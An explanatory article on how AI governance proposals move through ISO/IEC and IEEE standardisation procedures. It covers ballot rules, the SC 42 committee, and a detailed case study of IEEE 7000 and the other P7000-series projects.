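# How AI Governance Proposals Become International Standards

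## How a proposal becomes an international standard

A technical standard sets out agreed rules or guidelines that many people can apply repeatedly to a product, process or service. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers, the way computers write dates and the steps by which a laboratory checks its instruments. Since the late 2010s, international committees have also written standards for artificial intelligence. Some define terms, while others cover how companies manage the risks of the AI systems they sell or how operators keep control of automated systems. Many of the ideas in these standards first appeared elsewhere, such as in a book, a company's draft or a government code. To become an international standard, such a text must go through a formal procedure of drafts, comment periods and ballots, and people other than its author can rewrite it at most steps.

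International standards are voluntary when published, but wording that a few dozen people settle in a working group can become a condition of doing business. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, which binds the supplier to follow it. Auditors can certify firms against it, and when large customers start asking for the certificate, suppliers without one lose tenders. Lawmakers can also refer to a standard, and in the EU a company that follows an officially cited one is legally presumed to comply with the law. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

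The bodies that publish standards differ mainly in who their members are. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, have one national body per country as members, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom and SAC for China. Companies cannot join, but their staff take part through the national body, which gathers views at home and then casts the country's single vote. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, and the voters in its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), are individuals or, in some projects, organisations.

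In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have national members, as ISO and IEC do, but their final votes take each country's size into account. Every member must adopt a European Standard nationally and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications, lets companies, public agencies and universities join directly and write the drafts, but national bodies still have to vote on a full European Standard.

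### The ISO/IEC route, stage by stage

ISO/IEC (2026) replaced several overlapping sets of procedures with a single one in the 21st edition of their Directives, Part 1, in force since 5 October 2026. Most of the standards in the following sections were developed under earlier editions, but the required majorities are the same. ISO (2026) listed twenty main changes in a circular announcing the new edition, and none of them alters the votes that an International Standard needs.

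Each country chooses how closely to take part in each committee. A P-member (participating member) must contribute to meetings and vote on every formal question, though it may abstain. An O-member (observer) receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings, but cannot vote on the committee's own decisions. If a P-member misses a ballot, the Geneva office sends a reminder, and the country becomes an observer if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks.

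ISO numbers the stages. Stage 00, the preliminary work item, is optional. A simple majority of the P-members voting can use it to add a topic to the programme while people explore it or prepare an outline. Under the new rules, ISO automatically cancels the item if it has not moved on within 24 months.

Stage 10 is the new work item proposal (NP), submitted on Form 4. A proposal may come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the management boards or chief executives in Geneva, or an organisation in "category A liaison". Category A liaisons are non-profit membership organisations, worldwide or at least regional in reach, that the committee has admitted to its work. A company or researcher therefore needs one of these as a sponsor. The proposer nominates a project leader and should attach a first working draft, or at least an outline, which gives the proposer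 a strong influence on the starting text.

Only the P-members vote on the NP, over twelve weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Acceptance depends on two conditions:

- Two thirds of the P-members voting approve. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a negative vote without a written justification.
- Enough of the countries that approved also nominate experts to do the work: at least five in a committee with 17 or more P-members, four in a smaller one.

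In stage 20, a working group turns the proposer's text into a working draft (WD). P-members and category A liaisons appoint the group's experts, who act in a personal capacity and may disagree with the country that sent them. Category C liaison organisations can also join a single working group, but their representatives speak for their organisation. An outsider may attend at most two meetings as a guest. The group takes no formal votes and works until it reaches consensus on a draft.

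Stage 30 is the committee draft (CD). The secretariat sends it to all P- and O-members, who have eight weeks to comment, or up to sixteen if the chair allows. Liaison organisations may also comment, and ISO/IEC require committees to treat their comments like those of a country. The committee must respond to every comment. This stage is the main opportunity for countries to reshape the technical content, and it ends when the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting can settle the matter. Since October 2026, the chair can also skip the committee stage if the working group's experts already agree, a decision the committee itself previously had to make.

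At stage 40 the text becomes a Draft International Standard (DIS), and all national bodies, including those with no role in the committee, have twelve weeks to vote on it. The draft passes if two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The count excludes abstentions, as with the NP, and negative votes without technical comments. A country may not make a yes vote conditional on changes; if it finds the draft unacceptable, it has to vote no and give technical reasons.

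A DIS that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes in response to comments, the revised text goes to stage 50, the Final Draft International Standard (FDIS), for a six-week vote under the same two tests. The chair may instead choose one more DIS vote, lasting eight weeks. Nobody can alter the substance of an FDIS, so ISO files any comments for the next revision. ISO publishes the standard (stage 60) within six weeks of approval.

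The comment period and the ballots take 38 weeks in total at their default lengths. The rest of the time goes to drafting and working through comments. Under the new edition, ISO cancels a project that has not reached stage 50 within 36 months, with a single extension of up to twelve months. Previously, a committee could choose among several development tracks of different lengths.

### Two invented ballots

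Suppose a committee has 30 P-members and receives an NP for a standard on testing AI systems before release. Eighteen countries vote yes, six vote no and six abstain. Abstentions do not count, and neither does one of the negative votes, which comes without a justification. The proposal therefore has 18 of 23 votes, or 78%, which is over the required two thirds. But a committee of this size also needs five of the countries that voted yes to name an expert, and only four do. A fifth country names one, but its offer does not count because it abstained, so the proposal fails. The proposer then has two weeks to ask for a second, four-week call, and if one more of the eighteen finds an expert, the project starts. For a sponsor, finding countries with someone willing to spend two or three years on the text is harder than winning votes.

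Suppose the project reaches the DIS stage. All 30 P-members vote, 24 for and six against. Twelve other countries also vote, five for and seven against. Of the 42 votes, 13 (31%) are negative, which is above the limit of a quarter. The draft therefore fails, even though 80% of the countries that worked on it voted for it.

A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. If four of the 13 opponents had sent none, 9 of the 38 counted votes would have been negative, or 24%, and the draft would have passed. The quarter rule is stricter than the two-thirds rule in most ballots. When only P-members vote, a draft needs 75% in favour to satisfy the quarter rule, so the two-thirds rule decides the result only when countries outside the committee are clearly more favourable than those inside.

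If a Draft International Standard (DIS) fails its vote, the chair can put a revised draft to a new eight-week vote, send the text back to the committee stage, or convert it into a Technical Specification, which is a lesser document. Cancelling the project requires a committee decision.

### Consensus and normative language

ISO and IEC say they work by consensus, which they define as general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Participants must try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile them before reaching agreement, but they do not have to be unanimous.

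An objection is "sustained" only if its holders voice it at a minuted meeting, keep to it, and make up an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership judges these points case by case. If leaders find sustained opposition, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". An objector who still disagrees can appeal. A small group with a strong safety concern can therefore make sure that others hear it, but cannot hold up the text until they act on it.

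The verbs in a published text determine what its users must do. Part 2 of the Directives, which contains the drafting rules, reserves "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Users must follow the normative text to claim conformity; notes, examples and some annexes are only informative. If a standard says "The developer shall test the shutdown function before release", an auditor can fail a company that skipped the test. If "should" replaces "shall", the company can usually skip the test and still conform. Countries vote on whole drafts, so a working group normally makes this kind of change while going through the comments, and few people outside the group will notice it.

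The type of document sets an upper limit on all this.

| Document | What it can contain | Vote to start | Vote to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements and recommendations | Two thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from four or five countries | Two thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes negative |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The same, usually on a subject still under development | As above | Two thirds of P-members voting |
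| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | The same, for an urgent market need; expires after six years at most | Simple majority of P-members voting, plus experts | Simple majority of P-members voting |
| Technical Report (TR) | Information only: no requirements, recommendations or permissions | Simple majority of P-members voting, plus experts | Simple majority of P-members voting |

Drafts of the three lesser types skip the vote of all countries and go to a single eight-week ballot decided only by the P-members' votes. The committee stage is optional. A Technical Specification therefore suits a text on which countries cannot yet agree, and a committee can also fall back on one after a DIS or FDIS fails. A Technical Report is even easier to publish because it contains no requirements.

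### Fast track

Some texts are already finished when they reach ISO. Under the fast-track procedure, a sponsor could put an existing standard directly to the Draft International Standard (DIS) vote, skipping the working draft and committee stages. JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, had a parallel route for specifications from industry consortia that it had recognised as submitters. In October 2026 a single adoption process replaced both.

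A P-member, the committee's secretariat or a category A liaison can propose a published document if the organisation that owns it consents. A consortium can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter" and then propose its own documents. Recognition requires a two-thirds vote and initially lasts two years. For each document, the P-members then hold a four-week ballot on whether to begin, which also requires a two-thirds majority. If the ballot passes, the document goes to the ordinary DIS vote under the usual thresholds.

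Unlike the normal procedure, this route leaves the text unedited. If the draft passes and the comments can wait, ISO publishes it unchanged. If the comments call for immediate changes, the adoption ends, unless the proposer agreed at the outset that the document could move into the normal procedure. The original owner keeps the copyright in its own version, may keep charge of maintenance, and as a Recognized Submitter can withdraw the document at any time before publication. This route best protects the proposer's wording. A country that wants a stronger safety clause can only vote no or ask for the clause in the next edition.

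### The IEEE route

An IEEE standard begins when somebody takes an idea to a Standards Committee, which usually belongs to one of IEEE's technical societies. A study group may look into the idea first. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the group has six months from its first meeting, with one possible six-month extension, to submit a project authorization request (PAR). The PAR serves the same purpose as Form 4, but countries do not vote on it. Instead, a specialist committee, NesCom, reviews it and the IEEE SA Standards Board approves it. The authorisation lasts four years, after which the project may be withdrawn unless the Standards Committee obtains an extension.

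The PAR also determines who will vote. In an individual project, participants act on their own qualifications and experience. In an entity project, they represent a company, agency or university, and IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* allow them to act on its instructions. In both, meetings are open to all interested parties, and participants must disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for their participation. Ordinary working group members pay no membership fee in an individual project, so a single academic can join and help write the standard.

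When the working group has a draft, IEEE SA forms a separate balloting group. Its members need not have worked on the text, but they must belong to IEEE SA or pay a fee for the ballot. They classify themselves by interest, for example as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. An individual ballot should have at least ten voters, and an entity ballot at least five. The first ballot runs for at least 30 days, and at least 75% of the group must return their ballots. If fewer do, voting may stay open for up to 60 more days.

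Approval also takes 75%, according to the development principles in IEEE (2023), which require every negative comment to be considered even after a draft has passed. As at ISO, a negative vote counts towards the approval rate only if the voter explains it. If 80 people in a group of 100 vote, the return is 80%. If 54 of them approve, 17 disapprove with comments, five disapprove without comments and four abstain, the approval rate is 54 out of 71, or 76%, and the draft passes. It would have failed with 71% if the five unexplained objections had counted. A negative vote also stops counting if the group that resolves comments, made up of some or all of the working group, finds all of the voter's objections out of scope and tells the voter why.

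The working group revises the text and sends it back to the same voters for at least ten days, repeating this as often as necessary. A review committee, RevCom, then checks that the procedure was correct and the consensus real, and the Standards Board gives final approval with 75% of its voting members present. These last steps concern process, and IEEE SA hears appeals only about procedure. Technical disputes must be settled at or below the Standards Committee.

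ISO and IEEE give influence to different people. If a large company sends forty engineers to an ISO national body, they can shape that country's position, but the country still has one vote, the same as a country that sent one person. In an IEEE individual ballot, the same forty engineers have forty votes. IEEE SA's safeguards are the one-third cap and a rule against dominance, whose default remedy is to merge a dominating party's votes into one. However, the cap applies to each category, and people choose their own category. An expert without the backing of a national body or liaison organisation can join an ISO working group only for those two guest meetings, while IEEE is open to anyone with the time.

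### SC 42, the committee for AI

SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, is responsible for AI standards at ISO and IEC. According to the committee history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a plenary in Vladivostok in 2017 and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. The management boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal that November, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. ANSI, the US national body, runs the secretariat. Diab is still chair, and ISO lists his term as ending in 2027. The ISO/IEC Directives limit chairs to nine years in total, so a new chair should take over soon.

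Five working groups cover the core topics of foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. In November 2024 their convenors came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China respectively. Joint groups with other committees cover software testing, health informatics, functional safety (the engineering of systems whose failure could injure people), language technology and the auditing of AI systems.

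SC 42 has moved quickly for its field. At its April 2020 plenary it agreed to launch six ballots on new work item proposals (NPs), and all six had become approved projects by October. ISO now lists 59 SC 42 standards as contributing to the United Nations' development goals, which gives a rough idea of the catalogue's size. The committee had 19 category A liaison organisations at the end of 2024 and 26 by mid-2026, including IEEE, ETSI, the European Commission, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI. Each can submit a proposal using Form 4, but none can vote on it.

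### Five facts for each case

The eight cases in the following sections involve different bodies and procedures, but five facts make them comparable: who wrote the first text, before any committee changed it; who sponsored it by filing the Form 4, the PAR or the request for adoption; who took part in the drafting and who voted; how long the process took; and whether the safety-relevant clauses survived, and whether a "shall" in them became a "should". Safety-relevant clauses are those that require or recommend a measure against serious harm, such as a test, a limit, a shutdown function or a named person's duty to act.

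## IEEE 7000: from a textbook to an ISO standard

IEEE 7000-2021 is a standard for organisations that want to build ethical values such as privacy and fairness into their products. It sets out steps for identifying which values a product affects, ranking them, and turning them into requirements engineers can use. Much of the method comes from a textbook by Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. IEEE approved the standard in 2021, and ISO and IEC published the same text as an International Standard in 2022.

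### The initiative and the project

In April 2016 IEEE SA launched the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems. Its main publication is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide for technologists. John Havens, the programme's executive director, wrote on the education site Standards University that the first version covered more than eighty issues, with recommendations, and had over 100 contributors from AI, ethics, policy, academia and business. The initiative could recommend standards projects to IEEE SA but could not write standards itself.

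The first project it recommended was P7000 (IEEE puts a "P" before the number of a standard still in development). IEEE approved the PAR on 30 June 2016, and the sponsor was the Software & Systems Engineering Standards Committee of the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE, 2021). The working group first met that September in Piscataway, New Jersey, and online (IEEE Computer Society, *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes*, 2016). Havens was its first chair, and Ali Hessami later took over. Spiekermann was vice-chair throughout.

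P7000 seems to have drawn less on *Ethically Aligned Design* than Havens suggested when he described it and its sister projects as based on that document. The Standards Board approved the project less than three months after the initiative began, and the working group took its starting text from Spiekermann. The initiative's main contribution was probably to get the project started and publicise it.

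### Five years of drafting

Spiekermann's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (IEEE Technology and Society, 2022) describes how the standard was drafted, starting from the textbook *Ethical IT Innovation* (2016). The textbook drew on participatory design, in which future users help to shape a system, and on value sensitive design, an academic method for studying the values of the people a system affects. Starting from it settled, before anyone else had written any of the draft, that the standard would treat a system as a combination of people and technology, and that design teams would have to ask the people affected what they value instead of working through a ready-made list of principles.

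In the first phase, working group members answered two surveys about what they expected from the standard, listened to experts and companies, and read the existing literature. Many of them stressed that engineers have too little time and autonomy to work on anything beyond a product's functions. The group followed the structure of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an established standard on the processes for developing and running systems. Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017, a year after the PAR.

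Four subgroups refined that draft in the second phase, each working on one topic: the order of the processes, how to translate values into system requirements through risk analysis, control over data when a product depends on other companies' services, and the ethical theory. They had to decide how much philosophical vocabulary, such as "virtues" and "personal maxims", engineers could be expected to understand. They also had to decide how the method could fit with agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles with little documentation. Spiekermann and colleagues tried out the resulting 2018 draft in case studies.

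In the third phase, the working group spent two years revising the draft and answering more than a thousand comments from three ballots. The Standards Board approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021, nearly five years after the PAR, and IEEE published it on 15 September. Because the PAR was for four years, the sponsor must have obtained an extension.

Spiekermann counts 154 experts who were involved at some point, 34 working group members and 77 balloters. Of the balloters, 93% approved the standard, more than the required 75%. The participants were self-selected and included philosophers, theologians and consultants as well as engineers. The published standard lists 43 working group members instead of 34, perhaps because the two counts define membership differently. Of the 77 balloters, 18 were also in the working group, so about three quarters of the voters came from outside it. IEEE's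 rules allow this overlap. Annette Reilly, the technical editor, also belonged to the Standards Board when it approved the text. The list doesn't include employers, so we can't tell from it how many voters worked for technology companies.

### The five processes, with an example

The core of the standard is five processes. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) illustrates the method with a fashion retailer that wants to track where customers are inside its shop, with older customers as the target group.

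The team begins with **context exploration**, describing what the system will do, where people will use it and whom it will affect. Students in Vienna analysed the retailer's idea in two groups. One group had first read a list of value principles that included privacy, and it named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. The other group, which had not read the list, went to the shop, talked to older customers and found that they mostly wanted help on the spot. Privacy mattered less to them if they got that help in return for sharing their location.

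Next comes **value elicitation and prioritisation**. The team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy:

- Which values would the system promote or harm if very many people used it? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to the character of those affected in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the team's own principles does it touch that they would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

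The standard also encourages the team to ask a fourth question, drawn from the local ethical or spiritual tradition. The team then groups the answers around a few "core values". In the shop, one core value is helpfulness, which has "value qualities" such as quick access to sales staff. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team adds missing qualities from the law and the philosophical literature.

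Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values against seven criteria. For example, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, and the organisation should not use people merely as a means. The criteria also cover the environment and existing ethical guidelines. Privacy, which the customers had ranked second, moves up because the law protects it.

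In the third process, the team writes **ethical value requirements**. For privacy, one requirement could be that customers can easily give consent, based on information that a layperson understands at once. Some requirements have nothing to do with software. If an app has a button for calling a shop assistant, hiring enough assistants is also a requirement, because the button is useless without them.

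**Risk-based design** turns requirements into features. For each requirement, the team identifies what could prevent the system from meeting it (a threat) and adds a feature to counter it (a control). In the shop, one threat would be that customers in a hurry accept a long notice without reading it, and a control could be to keep tracking off until they have seen a two-sentence explanation. When health or security is at stake, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend a deeper impact assessment that rates the possible damage and likelihood of each threat, which they note other standards already cover.

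**Transparency management** runs alongside the other processes. The team records each value, requirement, threat and control in a "Value Register" and links them by number, so a reviewer can trace a feature such as a consent screen back to the value behind it. The organisation also uses this process to tell users and others about risks and how it has addressed them. A specially trained "Value Lead" guides the team, but everyone involved, including management, remains responsible for ethics.

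### The choice not to write mainly about AI

Although the project came out of an initiative on AI, the working group decided in its first months that the standard should not be primarily about better AI or ethical algorithms. Spiekermann's reason was that a focus on AI would have considerably narrowed the standard's mission.

There is a good case for not limiting the standard to AI. Spiekermann and Winkler open their article with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and the Volkswagen scandal, neither of which was about machine learning. They also compare how an American and a Russian voice assistant responded to "I am so sad". The American one said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the Russian one replied that nobody had said life was fun. Somebody has to choose between comfort and toughness whether a person or a model writes the reply. A general text also goes out of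 date more slowly, and the standard's introduction explicitly includes AI systems among the products it covers.

The drawback is that the standard offers little on problems specific to AI. Its scope excludes specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. Its annex on control over AI systems is only informative, meaning it sets no requirements. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in an assessment discussed below, found no detailed treatment of the risks from training data or from models whose workings nobody can inspect. It also judged that the standard's processes work best where the context of use is well defined, and less well for general-purpose AI.

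That last point seems the most serious. The shop example works because the team can visit the shop. A company whose chatbot answers hundreds of millions of people on any subject has no single place to visit, so it would have to run the process separately for many uses or settle for a vague description of all of them. The Global Initiative left AI-specific issues to its other projects, such as P7001 on transparency. This made IEEE 7000 weaker on serious harm from AI than its origins would suggest.

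### The choice to prescribe a process and no outcome

IEEE 7000 does not specify which values a product must respect, or how well it must respect them. Two companies can follow every step, rank their values differently, and both conform.

The students' results support this. The group with the list found what was on it, and only the group without it discovered what customers wanted. No general list would have included toughness or compassion in a voice assistant. It is also difficult to measure how ethical a system is, which *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), written while the standard was still being drafted, lists among the challenges for its method. An auditor can much more easily check whether a Value Register exists and whether its links are complete. The 77 self-selected voters, who came from several continents, would also have been unlikely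 to agree on one set of outcomes.

The argument against is that conformity then gives little information about the product. The team that builds the system also writes the thresholds in its requirements. One of the seven ranking criteria is that leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities "according to their own personal maxims", which is a weak safeguard if those maxims are bad. Havens hoped that organisations would one day be certified for P7000, and said they would have to demonstrate their analysis of people's values and their diligence in designing for them. That would be evidence of effort, which a buyer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

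IEEE 7000 gives priority to legal requirements, and a company that skips stakeholder involvement or the threat analysis does not conform. But the standard sets no general limit on what a product may do, and it requires no test or shutdown function for dangerous systems. Because it prescribes only a process, a product gets such measures only if its team decides it needs them. A ballot could not have removed these safety requirements, because the standard never contained them.

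### Through SC 7 to ISO

IEEE has been able to submit finished standards directly to ISO since the *ISO/IEEE Partner Standards Development Organization (PSDO) Cooperation Agreement* (2007), which ISO (2008) announced the following April. Before that, IEEE's network engineers sent their standards to ISO through BSI, the British national body (Haasz and Thompson, 2008).

The agreement between ISO and IEEE covers committees on transport systems and health informatics and five subcommittees of JTC 1, including SC 7, which handles software and systems engineering. ISO's Technical Management Board and IEEE can add other fields. SC 42 was not on the original list because it did not yet exist. SC 7 was the obvious counterpart for IEEE 7000 anyway, because the text came from IEEE's software engineering committee and took its structure from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288.

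The agreement offers two routes. In joint development, experts from both organisations write the text together, the ISO committee has three months to comment, and the two organisations share the copyright. In the fast track, which IEEE 7000 took, the ISO committee first holds a 30-day ballot on whether the world needs such a standard and whether to put IEEE's text to the vote. This ballot requires only a simple majority. All national bodies then have about five months to accept or reject the text as a final draft (FDIS), under the usual majority rules. IEEE keeps the copyright.

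The final vote on IEEE 7000 ran from 20 May to 7 October 2022. ISO published the standard as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), on 16 November, fourteen months after IEEE had published it and nearly six and a half years after the PAR.

The vote changed almost nothing in the text. The ISO edition adds a new cover, number and foreword to the IEEE standard, and keeps IEEE's copyright notice and list of participants. The foreword is mostly boilerplate. In the version sent out for the vote, it credited the wrong IEEE committee, the one for local computer networks, and the published edition corrects this.

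Because the standard went through SC 7, the AI experts in SC 42 had no committee ballot on the text, though their countries could vote on it at the end. The standard also became part of a series on life cycle management, where people looking for AI standards may not find it.

When BSI issued the British edition of *Systems and software engineering* (2022) in May 2023, it added a national foreword setting out the UK committee's reservations. The committee had not been able to give technical comments. It doubted that one can treat the ethical side of system design separately from the rest, and it urged caution because the standard "has not been widely used internationally". This last objection also raises the question of whether IEEE 7000 qualified for the fast track, which the 2007 agreement reserves for IEEE standards with "global use and acceptance". IEEE 7000 had been out for only eight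 months when the final vote opened.

In margin notes on the 2007 agreement, members of IEEE 802, the committee behind Ethernet and Wi-Fi, objected that joint development would give ISO a share of the copyright and with it control of the text. The fast track avoids this. If ISO later wants to revise the standard without IEEE, it needs a separate agreement to reuse IEEE's material. These terms seem close to the best that a proposer who cares about the wording could get.

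The ISO label is especially valuable in Europe. According to *Current status of ISO/IEC/IEEE PSDO agreement*, a 2025 draft letter by IEEE 802 chair James Gilb, the European Commission refuses to officially cite a European standard that makes an IEEE document a binding reference. Companies that follow that standard therefore get no presumption of compliance. The Commission does not object if ISO has published the same document. Gilb also complained that the partner process had recently broken down for some network standards, so later IEEE proposals may not get through as smoothly as this one did.

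### Evidence of use

Most of the public evidence comes from Spiekermann's own group. In three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Innovation management students who examined a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 distinct ways its platform could harm values and 63 ways it could promote them. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. These results show that people think of more when asked systematically, but not that the finished products were safer. An independent replication would carry more weight.

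The method is also hard to adopt late. At the telemedicine company, managers had already fixed the business purpose and were reluctant to change it. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, though he would definitely use the method again. Companies may have to give up suppliers that refuse access to their systems.

There is little evidence of adoption outside this group. The Joint Research Centre wrote in January 2023 that the standard was already being used in practice, but it named no adopters, and four months later the UK committee gave the opposite impression. Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) published interviews about the standard's construction and early adoption, which suggests that adoption was still at an early stage more than three years after the standard was published. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle,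 since IEEE offers the standard as a free download.

### Can it support the EU AI Act?

Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) published the most thorough official assessment, *AI Watch*, at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They reviewed eight IEEE documents against the draft AI Act. Two experts read each document separately, then agreed on a score for each of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the breadth of coverage multiplied by its depth. A standard that covered three quarters of an article at three quarters of the ideal depth would get 0.56.

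| Requirement in the draft AI Act | IEEE 7000 | P7001 (transparency, draft) | P7003 (bias, draft) | IEEE 7010 (well-being) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Record keeping | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Transparency to users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 | – |

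A dash means the reviewers gave no score because the document had little on the subject. They warned readers not to rely on the numbers alone. IEEE 7000 and P7003 both get 0.56 for risk management, but P7003 deals only with bias, over the whole life of a system, while IEEE 7000 covers all kinds of ethical risk and concentrates on the early stages of design.

Soler Garrido and colleagues compared IEEE 7000 with ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk management. They found the ISO/IEC document mostly informative and focused on risks to the organisation. IEEE 7000 is more prescriptive and concerns the product and the people it affects, which is closer to what the Act requires. They advised European standards writers to consider integrating IEEE 7000, and saw its adoption by ISO and IEC as an advantage because European bodies can adopt international standards more easily.

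They also concluded that the standard cannot by itself satisfy Article 9 of the Act, on risk management. Article 9 requires a process that covers a system's whole life, including monitoring after it is on the market, whereas IEEE 7000 mainly covers concept and development. IEEE 7000 also needs companion technical documents that list concrete AI risks and ways to treat them. And because it is neutral about values, a European version would have to give priority to health, safety and fundamental rights. It falls short as support for the law mainly because of the two drafting choices that made it widely applicable. A company can conform to it without having dealt with the particular risks that the Act is about, so an assessor would still have to examine which values the company chose.

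Filling these gaps within IEEE 7000 would require revising it, and IEEE lists no active revision project. Under the partner agreement, a review of the ISO edition is due within five years of publication, by November 2027. The UK committee has said it hopes to give its technical comments then.

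## The other IEEE P7000 proposals and what became of them

IEEE 7000 was the first project in a series. From December 2016 to 2019, IEEE authorised fourteen more, P7001 to P7014, on subjects ranging from robots that explain their actions to children's data. Nine have become published IEEE documents, three are still open after eight years or more, and two seem to have ended without a standard. The years in the table run from PAR approval to publication or, for open projects, to December 2026.

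| Project | Subject | PAR approved | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | December 2016 | Published March 2022 | 5.2 |
| P7002 | Data privacy process | 2016 or 2017 | Published 2022 | about 5 |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | 2017 | Published January 2025 | about 7.5 |
| P7004 | Child and student data | 2017, again in June 2020 | Open | over 9 |
| P7005 | Employers' handling of staff data | 2017 | Published 2021 | about 4 |
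| P7006 | AI agents that manage personal data | March 2017 | Apparently lapsed | – |
| P7007 | Formal vocabulary for ethical robotics | May 2017 | Published November 2021 | 4.5 |
| P7008 | Nudging by AI and robots | June 2017 | Open | 9.5 |
| P7009 | Fail-safe design | June 2017 | Published July 2024 | 7.1 |
| P7010 | Effects of AI on human well-being | 2017 | Published 2020 | about 3 |
| P7011 | Rating the trustworthiness of news sources | By 2018 | Open | 8 or more |
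| P7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | December 2017 | Published January 2026 | 8.1 |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | By 2019 | Apparently lapsed | – |
| P7014 | Emulated empathy | 2019 | Published June 2024 | about 5 |

The nine finished projects took a median of about five years, twice as long as their founders had expected. The PAR for P7009 allowed 28 months from approval to final review, and the chair of P7003 expected two and a half to three years in all.

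P7010 was the only one to finish in about three years, but it was published as a weaker type of document than first announced. IEEE announced it as a "Wellbeing Metrics Standard", in a notice reprinted in Intellectual Property Watch's *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017). IEEE now sells it as a Recommended Practice, a category whose provisions are mostly recommendations ("should") and seldom requirements ("shall").

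IEEE's Standards Board readily extends PARs that are about to expire. In December 2023 it extended P7008 to the end of 2025, according to its minutes (IEEE, 2023), and the project was still active in August 2026, so it must have received another extension. P7006 did not last that long. The original request, IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), gives an expiry date of 31 December 2021, and no standard seems to have followed. The board's December 2023 and December 2024 lists of projects withdrawn for inactivity include none from this series, so if the board withdrew P7006, it probably did so earlier.

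The dates on IEEE's project pages don't always show when a project began. IEEE (2025) gives September 2023 as the PAR date for P7003, the bias standard, but the working group was already meeting in 2017. The 2023 date probably marks a change to the old PAR, because a new PAR would have run until 2027, yet the board's minutes in IEEE (2025) record an extension on 11 December 2024. The board approved the finished standard the same day, so the extension was presumably a precaution in case the vote failed. Similarly, the current PAR for P7004 dates from June 2020, but IEEE Transmitter (2017) announced the project three years earlier.

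The series is still growing. IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, a July 2026 list kept by the committee on the social implications of technology, has about a dozen newer P70xx projects. One of them, P7022, covers generative and agentic AI in companies. IEEE authorised the project in March 2026, and the standard would require continuous monitoring and records of when problems are escalated to people. Its scope excludes controls on multi-step autonomous planning and mechanisms for correcting an agent's behaviour, which matter most if an agent does something dangerous.

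### Transparency in levels: IEEE 7001

P7001 started from a principle in *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Global Initiative's guide. According to IEEE, the idea behind the standard is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. Its very broad scope covers driverless cars, care robots, medical recommender systems and chatbots, and the OECD's catalogue entry, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, notes that it includes safety-critical systems. IEEE (2022) lists a committee on intelligent transport as the main sponsor and Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, as chair.

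Nobody can test a product against "always understandable", so the drafters turned the principle into scales. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe transparency as measurable and say that different people need different kinds of it. The draft set a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

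On the scale for users, level 1 requires only a manual with example situations, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, the user can ask the system for a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

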